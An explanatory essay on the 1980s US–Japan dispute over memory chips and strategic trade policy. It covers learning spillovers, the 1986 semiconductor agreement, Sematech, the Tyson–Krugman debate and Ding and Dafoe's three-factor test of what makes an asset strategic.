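# The 1980s US–Japan Debate over Strategic Industries and Ding and Dafoe's Test of Whether AI Is Strategic

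## Why did the United States come to call computer chips a strategic industry in the 1980s?

In the 1980s and early 1990s, Americans argued over whether Japan's gains in semiconductors and other high-technology industries harmed the United States, and whether some industries were "strategic" and so deserved government support. Much of the argument was about memory chips. The economist Laura Tyson made a qualified case for intervention, while her fellow economist Paul Krugman thought the harm was unproven. In 2021, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe revisited the dispute to work out what makes an asset strategic, and then asked whether artificial intelligence qualifies.

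### Japan's rise

Tyson, in *Managing Trade Conflict in High-Technology Industries*, traced the change through the exports of "science-based" industries, a group that includes electronics. Between 1970 and 1989, Japan's share of world exports in these industries rose from about 8 percent to about 17 percent, while the American share fell from about 29 percent to about 20 percent. Western Europe's share also fell. American high-technology exports still grew, from $9 billion in 1970 to $63 billion in 1986, unadjusted for inflation. But by 1989 Japan had passed the United States in electronics exports.

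The reversal came faster in chips. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) tracks the market for DRAMs (dynamic random access memories), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. American firms' share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while Japanese firms' share rose from under 30 percent to 75 percent. DRAMs suited a challenger because the design was fairly simple, success depended on careful mass production, and one maker's chip could replace another's.

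Japanese firms gained much of their market share by building factories when American firms held back. After the slump of 1974–75, American firms invested cautiously, and when demand surged in 1977 they could not fill their orders. By 1979, Japanese newcomers had taken 40 percent of the market for the 16K chip, which stores about 16,000 bits. The same thing happened in the next recession, and by the end of 1981 Japanese firms had 70 percent of the market for the 64K chip. Over 1978–85, Japanese firms spent about 28 percent of their sales revenue on new plant and equipment, compared with 16 percent for American firms, and their affiliated banks helped them through downturns.

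Many Americans attributed Japan's success in chips to its government. The government did help, but Irwin thinks its role was modest. A four-year program that began in 1976 gave chipmakers $200 million for joint research, plus interest-free loans. In 1986 the US government spent ten times as much as Japan's on semiconductor research, though mostly for defense. None of this did much to calm the argument. In *The U.S. Response to Foreign Industrial Targeting*, Krugman (1984) called the belief that unfair foreign governments had victimized the United States "virtual orthodoxy among many business and labor groups".

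### Learning, spillovers and the advantage of being first

The serious arguments for caring who makes memory chips, even if Japan sells good ones cheaply, start from the idea of an externality. This is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on others, so whoever decides on the activity ignores it. A beneficial externality is called a spillover. For example, when an engineer moves from one chipmaker to another, the new employer makes better chips using what she learned on the old one's production line, and the old employer earns nothing from it. A firm that considers only its own profit will therefore produce less than would be best for everyone, and a subsidy might in principle correct that.

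Production experience matters so much in this industry because chips are hard to make. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, note that as much as 90 percent of output may be defective early in a chip's life, and that the figure can fall below 10 percent as engineers adjust the process run by run. A producer's unit cost falls as its total past output grows, which economists call learning by doing. From quarterly data on seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992, Irwin and Klenow estimated that cost fell by about 20 percent each time total past output doubled. At that rate, a chip that costs $10 to make after the first million costs $8 after two million and $6.40 after four million.

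A rival that has made only a million chips then faces a competitor with half its costs. This first-mover advantage explains the fear that a country could lose an industry and never get it back. The history of memory chips only partly supports this fear. American firms lost their early lead because a new generation of chips appeared about every three years and gave rivals another chance to get ahead. The industry replied that DRAMs were "technology drivers", meaning that experience with one generation lowered costs in the next and in other kinds of chip. Irwin and Klenow tested whether experience carried over between DRAM generations and found a weak effect in two out of seven.

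Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, argued that research spillovers among computer firms are a reason to want those firms in America instead of Japan only if American firms cannot learn from Japanese research. He thought that many spillovers cross borders, because a firm can take apart a foreign product as easily as a domestic one, and that those most likely to stay within a country were the ones that pass through personal contact, as in Silicon Valley.

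Irwin and Klenow tested how far learning from production spread between DRAM makers. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one more, so companies kept a large part of the benefit. The rest spread to foreign firms as readily as to domestic ones, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others. These findings count against the claim that Japan was hoarding know-how that America had to win back, at least for know-how gained from production.

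Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) found further support for this in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*. Using data for 2004–19, they estimated a learning rate of about 22 percent and substantial spillovers across borders. They add a caution missing from the older argument: knowledge crosses borders largely because firms choose to license it, invest abroad or work with foreign customers, and firms can choose to withhold it.

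### How a small subsidy can capture a market

Spillovers are one reason for a government to favor an industry. Strategic trade theory, which James Brander and Barbara Spencer helped found in the early 1980s, supplied another. It shows when government support can help a country's firms win profits or spillovers in industries with few competitors. "Strategic" here is a game theory term for a commitment made in advance to change what a rival will do, and does not refer to national importance.

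Krugman explained the idea with two aircraft makers, Boeing in America and Airbus in Europe, each deciding whether to produce a 150-seat airliner. The whole output goes for export, so the model can treat a firm's profit as its country's gain. The market has room for one. The numbers, which are invented, show profit above the normal return on capital:

| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
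| **Boeing produces** | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Suppose Boeing has a head start and can commit to producing first. Airbus would lose 5 if it also produced, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100.

Before Boeing commits itself, Europe can promise Airbus a subsidy of 10 if it produces. Airbus then earns 5 if both firms produce and 110 if it produces alone. Both are more than the 0 it would earn by staying out, so it will produce whatever Boeing does. Boeing knows this and stays out, because producing would now lose it 5. The subsidy has raised Airbus's profit from 0 to 110. After subtracting the 10 that European taxpayers paid, Europe is 100 better off, all of it at America's expense.

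Krugman did not tabulate what happens if both governments pay, but his numbers settle it. With a subsidy of 10 each, both firms find it worthwhile to produce regardless of the other. Both enter, and each reports a profit of 5 that cost its taxpayers 10. Counting the subsidies as a cost, the two countries come out as follows:

| | Europe pays nothing | Europe subsidizes Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| **America pays nothing** | America 100, Europe 0 | America 0, Europe 100 |
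| **America subsidizes Boeing** | America 100, Europe 0 | America −5, Europe −5 |

The bottom right corner shows the subsidy war. With these numbers, once Europe has committed to its subsidy, America does better to give up the airliner than to match the subsidy, so the war happens only if both governments commit at the same time or one would rather lose money than give way. Krugman suspected that real cases were often worse. In European telecommunications equipment, each government protected its own suppliers, no supplier reached an efficient size, and no country stood to gain by stopping alone.

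The theory gave academic support to claims that businessmen had long made and economists had usually rejected. This made its founders uneasy. *New Case For Protectionism* (Nasar, 1985), an article in Fortune, reported Brander and Spencer's warning that protection was risky, and Krugman later defended free trade as a rule of thumb.

### From dumping complaints to the 1986 agreement

Chips fitted the theory fairly well. Firms must spend heavily on research and factories before the first sale, and large producers gain more from learning, so few firms can survive in memory chips. In a comment printed with Irwin's chapter, the economist Andrew Dick names two sources for the label "strategic". One was the new trade theory, which reached many policymakers through a 1984 conference in Washington. The other was the defense establishment, which had paid for much of the industry's early research and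 wanted a secure domestic supply. Industry bodies added that computers and weapons depended on chips. Irwin and Klenow record that a National Research Council working group was calling semiconductors a "strategic industry" by 1992.

The campaign began with five chip executives, who founded the Semiconductor Industry Association in 1977. When industry leaders warned President Carter's trade representative that the Japanese were coming, he reportedly answered, "So?" In 1982 William Brock, President Reagan's trade representative, advised the association against filing a formal complaint because the case looked weak.

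The slump of 1985 changed the reception. Computer sales dipped, and the price of a 256K chip fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by the middle of 1985. All but two of the American firms that sold DRAMs on the open market, Texas Instruments and Micron, gave them up. The dollar was high, the trade deficit was large, and the Reagan administration wanted to show Congress that it could be tough with Japan. Several complaints followed within months:

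- In June the association filed a petition under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair foreign practices. It argued that Japan's market was closed, since American firms had 83 percent of sales at home and 55 percent in Europe but only 11 percent in Japan.
- Ten days later Micron accused Japanese firms of dumping 64K chips, that is, of selling them in America below the price at home or below the cost of production.
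- In September Intel and two other firms made the same charge about EPROMs, a type of memory chip that keeps its contents without power.
- In December the Commerce Department opened a dumping case of its own on chips of 256K and above.

The evidence for these complaints was mixed. The Commerce Department found that Japanese firms were selling 64K chips at about 21 percent below fair value. Irwin points out that the department calculated "fair value" from estimated costs plus a profit, and that the one Japanese firm with verifiable accounts had made more than the 8 percent profit the law assumes. Japan's share of American purchases of 64K chips had also fallen, from 29 percent in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985. A government working group attributed three-quarters of the American firms' lost revenue in 1985 to falling demand, and Japanese firms were losing money and laying off workers too. On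 market access, the petition showed that American firms sold little in Japan, but it identified no current government barrier that explained this.

The security agencies were also divided over whether to support the industry. The Central Intelligence Agency worried about dependence on foreign chips. The Defense Department stayed neutral, partly because some of its officials wanted cheap components from an ally, and the National Security Council opposed any trade action against Japan. The share of American chip output bought by the military had fallen from about half in the early 1960s to a tenth by 1981.

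With duties about to take effect, Japan agreed to a settlement on July 30, 1986, and the two governments signed it in September. Every quarter, the Commerce Department would use Japanese exporters' reported costs to set a minimum American price for each company. Japan would also monitor export prices in other countries. In a secret side letter, Japan recognized the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms' sales would reach slightly above 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, and considered that this "can be realized". American officials treated this as a promise, but Japanese officials denied that it was one. Critics called the agreement managed trade, meaning trade governed by agreed quantities or market shares instead of general rules.

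### Tariffs, dearer chips and the 1991 renewal

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry could raise export prices mainly by getting Japanese firms to make and ship fewer chips. The firms evaded its guidance at first, and cheap chips kept appearing in other Asian markets. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese market was 8.5 percent just before the agreement and had barely changed by the end of the year.

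On April 17, 1987, President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The tariffs on $135 million of these goods were a response to continued dumping in third countries, and those on the other $165 million were a response to the lack of progress in Japan's own market. The United States lifted the tariffs tied to dumping by November and kept the rest until 1991. Irwin describes the tariffs as the first retaliation of their kind against Japan since World War II.

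Japanese firms now followed their ministry more closely, and chip prices rose. A 256K chip cost about $2.20 at the end of 1986 and $3.50 at the end of 1988, in a business where prices normally fall every year. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a boom in computer sales, and to a lesser extent to the Japanese production cuts. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that higher chip prices added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*, an article hostile to the agreement. EPROM prices did not jump in the same way, although the agreement set minimum prices for those chips too. American firms had never stopped making EPROMs, and Japanese firms had a much smaller share of that market.

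The largest gains went to the firms the agreement had aimed to restrain. Market analysts estimated that Japanese firms made $1.2 billion in profit on the newer one-megabit chip in 1988 alone. Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Ann Elliott, in a rough calculation cited by Irwin, estimated that the agreement cost buyers $1.2 billion and gave American chipmakers $260 million and foreign ones $835 million. In Krugman's airliner game, policy moves profit from the foreign firm to the domestic one. If these estimates are roughly right, the chip agreement instead gave most of the gains to foreign firms. High prices also helped Samsung and other Korean firms enter the market, while the American companies that had stopped making DRAMs never resumed. A plan for a joint American producer, U.S. Memories, collapsed in January 1990 because it lacked money and committed buyers.

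American computer makers, who had to buy the chips, organized against the agreement in 1989. The June 1991 renewal reflected a bargain between them and the chipmakers. It dropped the minimum prices and moved the 20 percent figure into the public text, with a statement that the figure was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". The United States lifted the remaining tariffs. In *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, Flamm (1993) called the renewed arrangement the continuation of "a controversial experiment in trade policy". His later book, *Mismanaged Trade*, argued for new international rules on how governments and firms may behave in high-technology industries.

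The foreign share of Japan's chip market rose from 13.4 percent in early 1991 to 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992, surprising most observers, then slipped to about 18 percent in mid-1993. Irwin credits pressure from the Japanese ministry and a greater effort by American firms to sell there, and finds little evidence that a change in the kinds of chips Japan needed caused the increase. So the market-share target probably had some effect.

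He is much less impressed by the word "strategic". He thinks the dispute followed the same pattern as earlier ones over textiles, televisions and cars. The industry did appeal to Washington loudly during its recessions in 1981–82 and 1985, and was quiet during the boom in between. This timing is good evidence about why the industry asked for help when it did, but it does not settle whether chips have special economic value, since an industry with real spillovers would also complain most loudly when it was losing money.

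### Sematech

The federal government also helped pay for research. In August 1987 fourteen American firms, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, set up Sematech (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), a consortium to improve the way its members made chips. The Defense Department contributed up to $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff at the laboratory in Austin, Texas. Sematech made no chips for sale. It did not admit foreign-owned firms, and in 1988 it turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary.

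Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked how the Sematech consortium affected its members' own research budgets. If Sematech committed firms to more of the research that benefits everyone but that each would otherwise leave to the others, members' total research spending should rise, and there would be a case for the subsidy. If it instead let firms share work that each had been doing separately, spending should fall with no loss of knowledge, but the firms would have had enough reason to cooperate without public money.

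The data covered 71 American chip firms between 1970 and 1993, six of them Sematech members. Members spent 10.5 percent of sales on research before 1988 and 11.4 percent afterwards. Non-members' spending rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent, though newly founded firms that do a lot of research could account for some of that. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared members with non-members while allowing for each firm's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age and conditions in each year. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. In 1991 that was about $300 million, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending.

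The result favors the sharing explanation, which weakens the case for the subsidy but doesn't mean Sematech failed. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, while contributing about $17 million a year. The estimate is limited because firms chose whether to join, and because it captures only the difference between members and non-members, so it would miss any effect Sematech had on both. The productivity figures were too erratic to show an effect in either direction. Some observers gave Sematech part of the credit for the American industry's recovery after 1987, but Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar fell sharply in the same years, the trade agreement weakened Japanese competition, and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors, where American firms were strong.

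## Do high-technology industries deserve special support, as Tyson argued and Krugman doubted?

In 1992 Laura Tyson published *Who's Bashing Whom?*, a book of case studies on trade conflict in chips, aircraft and electronics. President Clinton then chose her to chair his Council of Economic Advisers, and several prominent economists objected in public. Krugman praised another appointee, Alan Blinder, for "necessary analytical skills that Laura Tyson lacks". Yet Krugman and Tyson both thought that high-technology markets were imperfect and that a government could, in theory, do better than free trade. They disagreed about how large the gains would be and whether a real government could achieve them.

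### Tyson's "cautious activism"

Older trade theory explains most trade by inherited differences between countries. Australia, for example, exports wool because its land and climate suit sheep. Tyson objected that the United States, Japan and Western Europe have much the same capital and skilled labor, yet sell one another cars, computers and telecommunications equipment. She attributed this trade to large-scale production, experience, national tastes and technical skill. Countries create these advantages over time, and their institutions affect which ones they get. Japanese engineers, for example, tended to stay with one employer for life, while American engineers changed jobs often and took what they knew with them.

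Tyson also thought that learning and spillovers made these industries very different from a textbook competitive market. She therefore saw no reason to presume that the market would do better than the government, and if anything she presumed the reverse. James Galbraith, an economist who defended her in The American Prospect in 1993, picked out the boldest sentence in her book: "what we as a nation make and what we trade matter". A dollar's worth of shoes might do as much for the trade balance as a dollar's worth of computers, but computers did more for wages, skills and research. High-technology industries did 60 percent of American industrial research with 20 percent of industrial output, and they paid well. Tyson cited studies in which industrial research benefited society much more than it benefited the firms that paid for it. These figures show where spillovers are likely to arise, but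 not how much of the benefit stays in the country that pays for the research.

Other governments were already intervening, so Tyson did not think free trade was a realistic alternative. In 1985 domestic firms supplied about 94 percent of Japan's high-technology market, much as they had for two decades. Domestic firms' share was 84 percent in the United States, 60 percent in France and 43 percent in West Germany. Tyson cared more about where firms made things than about who owned them, because companies could now spread their work across several countries.

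Tyson's long-term remedy was better international rules. The existing ones were weak. A 1979 code on government purchasing had opened only about half of that purchasing worldwide to competitive bidding, and an aircraft code of the same year had not stopped European subsidies to Airbus. She wanted rules that stated exactly what governments could do, with monitoring and penalties. She also wanted them to cover domestic matters such as competition policy, though she recognized that agreement gets harder as negotiations take in more policies and interests.

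Tyson would accept managed trade where rules failed. She preferred agreements that opened foreign markets over measures that closed the American one. Consistent with this preference, she thought the 1986 chip agreement's market-share target had worked, but that its antidumping provisions had encouraged Japanese firms to collude on prices.

Tyson's simplest success story was about cellular phones. In the mid-1980s Motorola made the most compact model on the market, but Japanese licensing restrictions kept it out of the region around Tokyo and Nagoya, officially because radio frequencies were scarce. American officials threatened retaliation, and in June 1990 Japan made the frequencies available. Motorola sold more phones and Japanese buyers had more choice. The episode is good evidence that pressure can remove a barrier, but weaker evidence that high technology is special, since a similar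 threat might help an American shoemaker just as much.

Anne Krueger, a leading trade economist, urged her colleagues to take Tyson's book seriously but found its central message poorly focused. She complained that Tyson never explained systematically why governments should set quantities when they had other instruments. Krueger added that for much of the book Tyson seemed to favor a civilian industrial policy instead, because trade policy was inadequate. Galbraith defended the book by arguing that its cases were too varied to yield general rules, which more or less concedes that Tyson gave no systematic explanation.

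Robert Kuttner gave a better answer in a later article in The American Prospect. He argued that a temporary target can be evidence of good faith when a market is closed in practice. This fits the chip dispute, where the American industry could not identify a current government barrier that explained its low sales in Japan. Officials could at least count sales. But low sales could also mean that Japanese buyers preferred Japanese chips, and a target does not distinguish that preference from a closed market.

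### Krugman's search for the harm

In his 1984 paper, Krugman began by observing that foreign subsidies can benefit the United States. If European governments pay to make steel cheaper, American buyers gain, and the United States might reasonably "send a note of thanks". Foreign subsidies could also worsen the terms of trade, meaning the price of a country's exports relative to its imports, but he calculated that this had cost the United States at most about 0.12 percent of income growth a year. He argued that foreign policies would do serious harm only if they aggravated an existing problem in the American economy, and he examined four ways this could happen.

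Unemployment was the most familiar concern. American factories produced 36 percent of the advanced economies' manufacturing output in both 1973 and 1982, and the American share of those economies' industrial employment had risen. Manufacturing had done badly in all these countries, so Krugman saw no sign that jobs had moved abroad on a large scale.

Workers might also have been pushed out of good jobs into worse ones. Krugman accepted that many individuals suffered this way, but in most cases consumers gained at least as much from lower prices as the workers lost. The nation as a whole could lose if a strong union, for example, had kept wages unusually high. He found that carmaking was the only American industry that combined high wages with a bad trade performance between 1973 and 1981, though steel would have been a second without protection. Japan's government had given its carmakers little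 support since the early 1960s, so it was hard to blame industrial policy for their success.

A third possibility was that foreign governments had captured profits for their own firms, as Europe does in the airliner game. Krugman could not find a targeted industry that had earned high profits. Airbus still needed public money, and Japanese firms had won the market for 64K memory chips through a price war that left them little return. He suspected that governments had too many other motives, such as prestige and employment, to pursue profits effectively. The theory's case for subsidies also depended on how firms compete. An export subsidy pays if each firm chooses its output while taking its rival's output as given. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman had shown that, if firms behave differently, the best policy may be free trade or even a tax on exports.

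Krugman considered the remaining argument, spillovers, the most serious worry. He distinguished, as he would again in 1987, between product designs, which rivals anywhere could copy, and knowledge of how to innovate, which stayed local. He thought production know-how hardly spread at all, even between two plants of the same firm.

A foreign subsidy would hurt the United States mainly if it drew away local knowledge of how to innovate. But Japan had concentrated on memory chips, which were standardized products for which low cost and reliability mattered more than design skill. Krugman concluded that Japan had targeted the part of the industry least likely to produce spillovers that stayed in Japan.

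Krugman concluded that foreign industrial policies had altered trade without seriously harming the United States. The evidence on jobs and wages is fairly strong. On spillovers, he studied only one industry and relied on qualitative descriptions, so his failure to find evidence of harm does not show that there was none.

### Output and purchasing power

Ten years later, Krugman attacked a cruder idea, that countries compete the way companies do. In his Foreign Affairs essay *Competitiveness*, Krugman (1994) took up the definition in Tyson's book, that a country is competitive if it can sell its goods against international competition while its citizens enjoy a rising and sustainable standard of living. He pointed out that in a country with little trade, living standards depend almost entirely on domestic productivity, however fast productivity grows elsewhere. Trade could change this, because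 a country that had to keep cutting its export prices to sell anything might produce more each year and yet be able to buy less.

He could use official statistics to test whether this had happened. Real gross national product (GNP) measures how much a country produces, while "command GNP" measures how much that output can buy, by valuing exports according to the price of imports. Suppose that America exports an airliner and spends the money on a million barrels of oil. If the price of oil then doubles, the airliner buys only half a million barrels. Command GNP falls, but real GNP stays the same because America still produces one airliner.

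Krugman compared the two measures for the years of fast growth before 1973 and the slow years that followed:

| Growth per hour worked, percent a year | 1959–73 | 1973–90 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (real GNP) | 1.85 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| Purchasing power (command GNP) | 1.87 | 0.65 | 1.22 |

Krugman calculated that slower domestic productivity growth explained 91 percent of the slowdown in purchasing power growth. Worse terms of trade could explain only the rest, about a tenth of a percentage point a year. He reported similar results for Japan and the European Community. One reason was that the United States still produced almost 90 percent of its output for its own use. Another was that industrial countries, unlike rival companies such as Coca-Cola and Pepsi, are one another's customers and suppliers.

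Krugman granted that there is "always a rivalry for status and power", in which countries that grow faster rise in rank. But he was answering people who predicted a loss of living standards, so his figures don't show whether Japan's gains reduced American power.

They also do not settle Tyson's main economic argument. If Japanese competition had shrunk American industries that passed useful knowledge to the rest of the economy, American productivity would have grown more slowly, and Krugman's calculation would have counted the loss as domestic. The 91 percent figure is strong evidence against the idea that falling export prices ruined American living standards, but it cannot show why productivity slowed.

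Krugman also accused writers on competitiveness of careless arithmetic. The economist Lester Thurow, for example, blamed trade deficits for a 6 percent fall in American real wages. Thurow said the deficits had moved a million workers out of manufacturing, where wages were 30 percent higher than in services. A million workers were less than 1 percent of the labor force, so Krugman calculated that the move could have lowered the average wage by less than 0.3 percent, a twentieth of the 6 percent fall.

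The replies came from people who thought that a country's mix of industries mattered. Thurow wrote "Microchips, Not Potato Chips", and Clyde Prestowitz, a former trade negotiator and an advocate of strategic trade policy, wrote "Playing to Win". Stephen Cohen, a colleague of Tyson's at Berkeley who had argued with John Zysman that "manufacturing matters", wrote "Speaking Freely". Krugman answered with "Proving My Point", and the Council on Foreign Relations collected the exchange in a reader also titled *Competitiveness* (1994). A review of his book *Peddling Prosperity* (1994) in The New York Review of Books disagreed with him more mildly. It argued that foreign trade barriers did lower American living standards and that removing them could be important, though less so than training, research and investment at home.

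Krugman and Tyson disagreed less on policy than their quarrel suggests. Krugman wrote a broadly favorable review of her book and included it in *Pop Internationalism* (1996). Kuttner noted that Krugman, despite his scorn for industrial policy, had proposed in 1990 that the government subsidize a few "strategic" high-technology sectors. Krugman had suggested that $10 billion a year for industrial research consortia "would produce at least some benefits".

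His objection was mostly about size and competence. *Making Sense of the Competitiveness Debate* (Krugman 1996) works through a case generous to the other side. American officials hoped that a fully open Japanese market would add $20 billion a year to American exports. If each high-technology worker adds $80,000 of value, that means 250,000 jobs. Tyson had estimated that such jobs paid 15 percent more than others, or about $6,000 a year. The gain in wages would be $1.5 billion, roughly one-fortieth of 1 percent of the American economy. When Krugman showed business leaders this calculation, they wanted to count the workers' entire pay as a gain, as if the workers would otherwise have been idle. He took this to mean that politicians would use subtle arguments for intervention as cover for ordinary protection.

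Krugman's calculation shows that better-paid jobs could not make trade policy a major source of prosperity. But a gain that is small relative to the whole economy can still be worth having if the policy that produces it costs little. The calculation also leaves out the value of spillovers, which Tyson thought markets undervalued.

### Testing the argument on memory chips

The American chip industry believed that Japan had used its closed home market to build an export industry. Krugman had shown in 1984 how this could work, using an imaginary product, the digital widget. One firm in each of two countries can develop it for $7 million and then make any number at no further cost. If both enter, competition drives the price to $2 and each earns $1 million. Now suppose the home country bans imports. The foreign firm would lose $3 million if it entered, because it could sell only in its own country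 and would have to share that market. It stays out, and the home firm sells in both countries at $3 and earns $11 million. Home buyers are $3.5 million worse off because of the higher price, but the home firm gains $10 million, so the country gains $6.5 million overall.

Richard Baldwin and Krugman then tested the idea on a real chip in *Market Access and International Competition* (1986). They modeled a market with few firms and strong learning effects, and chose the model's numbers to match the rivalry between American and Japanese makers of 16K memories from 1978 to 1983. When they opened Japan's market in the model, Japanese firms could no longer compete abroad or even at home. This result supports the American industry's claim that protection had been crucial to Japan's exports. But in the model, protection also left Japan worse off overall, unlike the import ban in the widget example.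 The simulation assumes that Japan's market was closed, which was disputed, and a loss for Japan does not imply that America escaped harm. Still, the result counts against the belief that a policy must be benefiting a country because its exports are rising.

Forecasts about chips were also wrong. Krugman recalled that around 1989, experts expected a few Japanese firms to monopolize memory chips and then lead the whole industry. Instead, other Asian firms entered the market, and American firms stayed ahead in sophisticated special-purpose chips. Krugman concluded that even specialists did not understand this fairly simple industry well enough to guide a government. The episode supports his point about forecasts, but it does not clearly show what would have happened without intervention, because the 1986 agreement raised chip prices and so helped Korean firms enter the market.

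Krugman had assumed that production know-how stayed inside the firm. Irwin and Klenow's study, the best evidence on spillovers, found instead that a firm learned about a third as much from a chip made by another firm as from one of its own. A firm with a tenth of world output would therefore get three-quarters of its effective experience from other firms, because they would make nine chips for each of its own, and those nine would add as much experience as three of its own. But foreign rivals learned as much as domestic ones did, so the finding did not help the case for national support.

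Whether a country gains from funding research depends on how much of the benefit stays within its borders. Suppose the American government spends $100 million on research that would not otherwise happen, and other firms gain knowledge worth $150 million from it. If all those firms are American, the country gains $50 million. If half the benefit goes abroad, American firms receive only $75 million and the country loses $25 million, although the world as a whole is still better off. If Japan pays for the research instead, American firms receive their $75 million at no cost to the United States. Spillovers that cross borders are thus a reason for governments to share the cost of research, but they give a country little reason to outbid its rivals or fear their subsidies.

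For production know-how in memory chips, the evidence favors Krugman. Tyson's argument is stronger where knowledge stays local. Krugman agreed that some of it does, but neither his work nor Irwin and Klenow's measured how much that local knowledge is worth. Knowledge can also become harder to move between countries. Goldberg and her colleagues warned that much of the learning between countries depends on firms' willingness to share what they know. Firms can stop sharing, and governments can forbid it. Tyson had already noticed governments trying to keep foreigners out of the research they paid for, which she called "a kind of technological mercantilism". Sematech's refusal to admit Hitachi's American subsidiary was a US example.

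## How do Ding and Dafoe decide what is strategic, and what did they find in the 1980s?

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Holding the Edge* (1989), a study for the Senate Armed Services Committee, gave Congress three choices about the industries behind American weapons. Congress could require every component to come from American factories, leave the matter to the market, or pick some industries that had to stay in the country and let the others leave. The third choice requires a rule for picking industries, and *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) proposes one. It calls a good or technology strategic if it has an important, rivalrous externality, so that it needs attention from the highest levels of the state. Without that attention, firms and military organizations will produce too much or too little of it.

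### Multiplying three factors

The rule takes the form of a product:

*strategic level = importance × externality × rivalry factor*

Importance is the asset's economic and military value. The externality term is the size of its unpriced effects on others, and the rivalry factor is how much those effects help or harm one nation relative to its rivals. Ding and Dafoe call the rivalry factor "nationalization", but they don't mean state ownership.

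Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on one of them is not strategic at all, however well it does on the others. Here is an invented example, with each factor scored from 0 to 1:

| | Importance | Externality | Rivalry factor | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asset A** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.081 |
| **Asset B** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 |

Asset A has the larger sum, but its low externality score makes its product smaller. Raising that score from 0.1 to 0.2 would double the product, while raising the asset's importance score from 0.9 to 1 would increase the product by only a ninth.

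Machine guns resemble Asset A. They matter in war, but armies already have good reason to buy enough of them, so no president needs to step in. ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, falls short on rivalry. Fusion power could be enormously valuable, and no company would pay for the research on its own, but the member countries share the results, so none gains an advantage over the others. Aircraft engines rate highly on all three factors.

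A military organization, like a firm, can ignore benefits to others, even when those others are on its own side. The Office of Technology Assessment described one way this happened in the Pentagon's slow adoption of fiber optics. A program manager who put the new technology into a weapon risked delays and higher costs, but the advantages would usually appear after someone else had taken over the job, since program managers in 1986 stayed about two years on average.

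### Engines, railroads and nitrates

The formula draws on three older schools of thought. One school called an asset strategic if it mattered for fighting a war. Ding and Dafoe count both military and economic value toward importance, and they use the machine gun to explain why they think importance alone is not enough. Another school asked how easily a country could find a substitute if supplies stopped. The third, strategic trade theory, contributed the idea of externalities and the advantages of an early lead, though its models dealt with profits and largely left out war.

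From this material they identified three "logics", or ways in which an externality can make an asset strategic. Under the cumulative logic, early leads, scale or experience create high barriers to later entrants. Aircraft engine makers, for example, have spent decades learning how to keep metal parts working in extreme heat, and a newcomer cannot simply buy that experience. A firm deciding whether to leave the business considers its own future profits, but not the harm to its country if the country cannot re-enter the industry later.

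The infrastructure logic applies to an asset that benefits many other parts of the economy or the military when its makers cannot capture those gains. A railroad lets farmers reach distant markets and armies move troops quickly. The railroad company can charge for tickets and freight, but not for the full rise in nearby land values or the gain in national defense, so it may build too little track.

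An asset is strategic under the dependency logic if it is essential, has few substitutes and could be cut off. Before the First World War, Germany imported nitrates from Chile for fertilizer and explosives. Merchants buying the cheapest nitrates had no reason to consider whether a war would cut off the country's supply. The British blockade then stopped the shipments, and Germany could keep fighting largely because its chemical industry quickly expanded a new process for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air.

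The logics can conflict. Before the same war, Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, moved it from coal to oil. Oil made the whole fleet faster and easier to refuel, but also made it depend on distant wells, because Britain had plenty of coal and almost no oil of its own. So the government bought a controlling stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company in 1914. A high strategic score would have been a reason to think hard about oil, but would not have settled whether to adopt it.

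Tyson valued high-technology industries both for the knowledge they passed to the rest of the economy and for the experience that kept competitors out. Ding and Dafoe also separate these two benefits, putting the first under the infrastructure logic and the second under the cumulative logic. The separation is useful because the two can call for different policies. A country can get most of the benefit of railroads with imported locomotives, but it does not gain experience in making aircraft engines by importing them.

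Ding and Dafoe do not answer Krugman's 1994 essay on competitiveness, and cite him only as the editor of a 1986 volume on strategic trade policy. This matters because their rivalry factor assumes that one nation's gain can be another's loss. Krugman accepted this for status and power, but found little evidence of it in living standards. The factor is therefore easier to defend for an asset with military uses than for one whose value is purely commercial.

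### Machine tools and the trouble with whole sectors

Ding and Dafoe then reviewed American technology assessments from the years of rivalry with Japan, looking for assets that officials had wrongly treated as strategic and strategic assets they had overlooked. Officials judged some assets correctly, recognizing, for example, that supercomputers were more strategic than steel. Both were important, but many countries made steel and buyers could switch suppliers, while few firms could build a supercomputer. The US still protected steel from imports, so trade policy did not always follow this distinction.

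The lists of "critical technologies" that government bodies and industry groups drew up around 1990 were less helpful because they lacked clear criteria. A technology's place on a list does not show whether the danger is losing experience, losing the technology's benefits for other industries, or being cut off from supplies. A government might respond to the first danger by subsidizing producers, to the second by spreading the technology more widely, and to the third by stockpiling.

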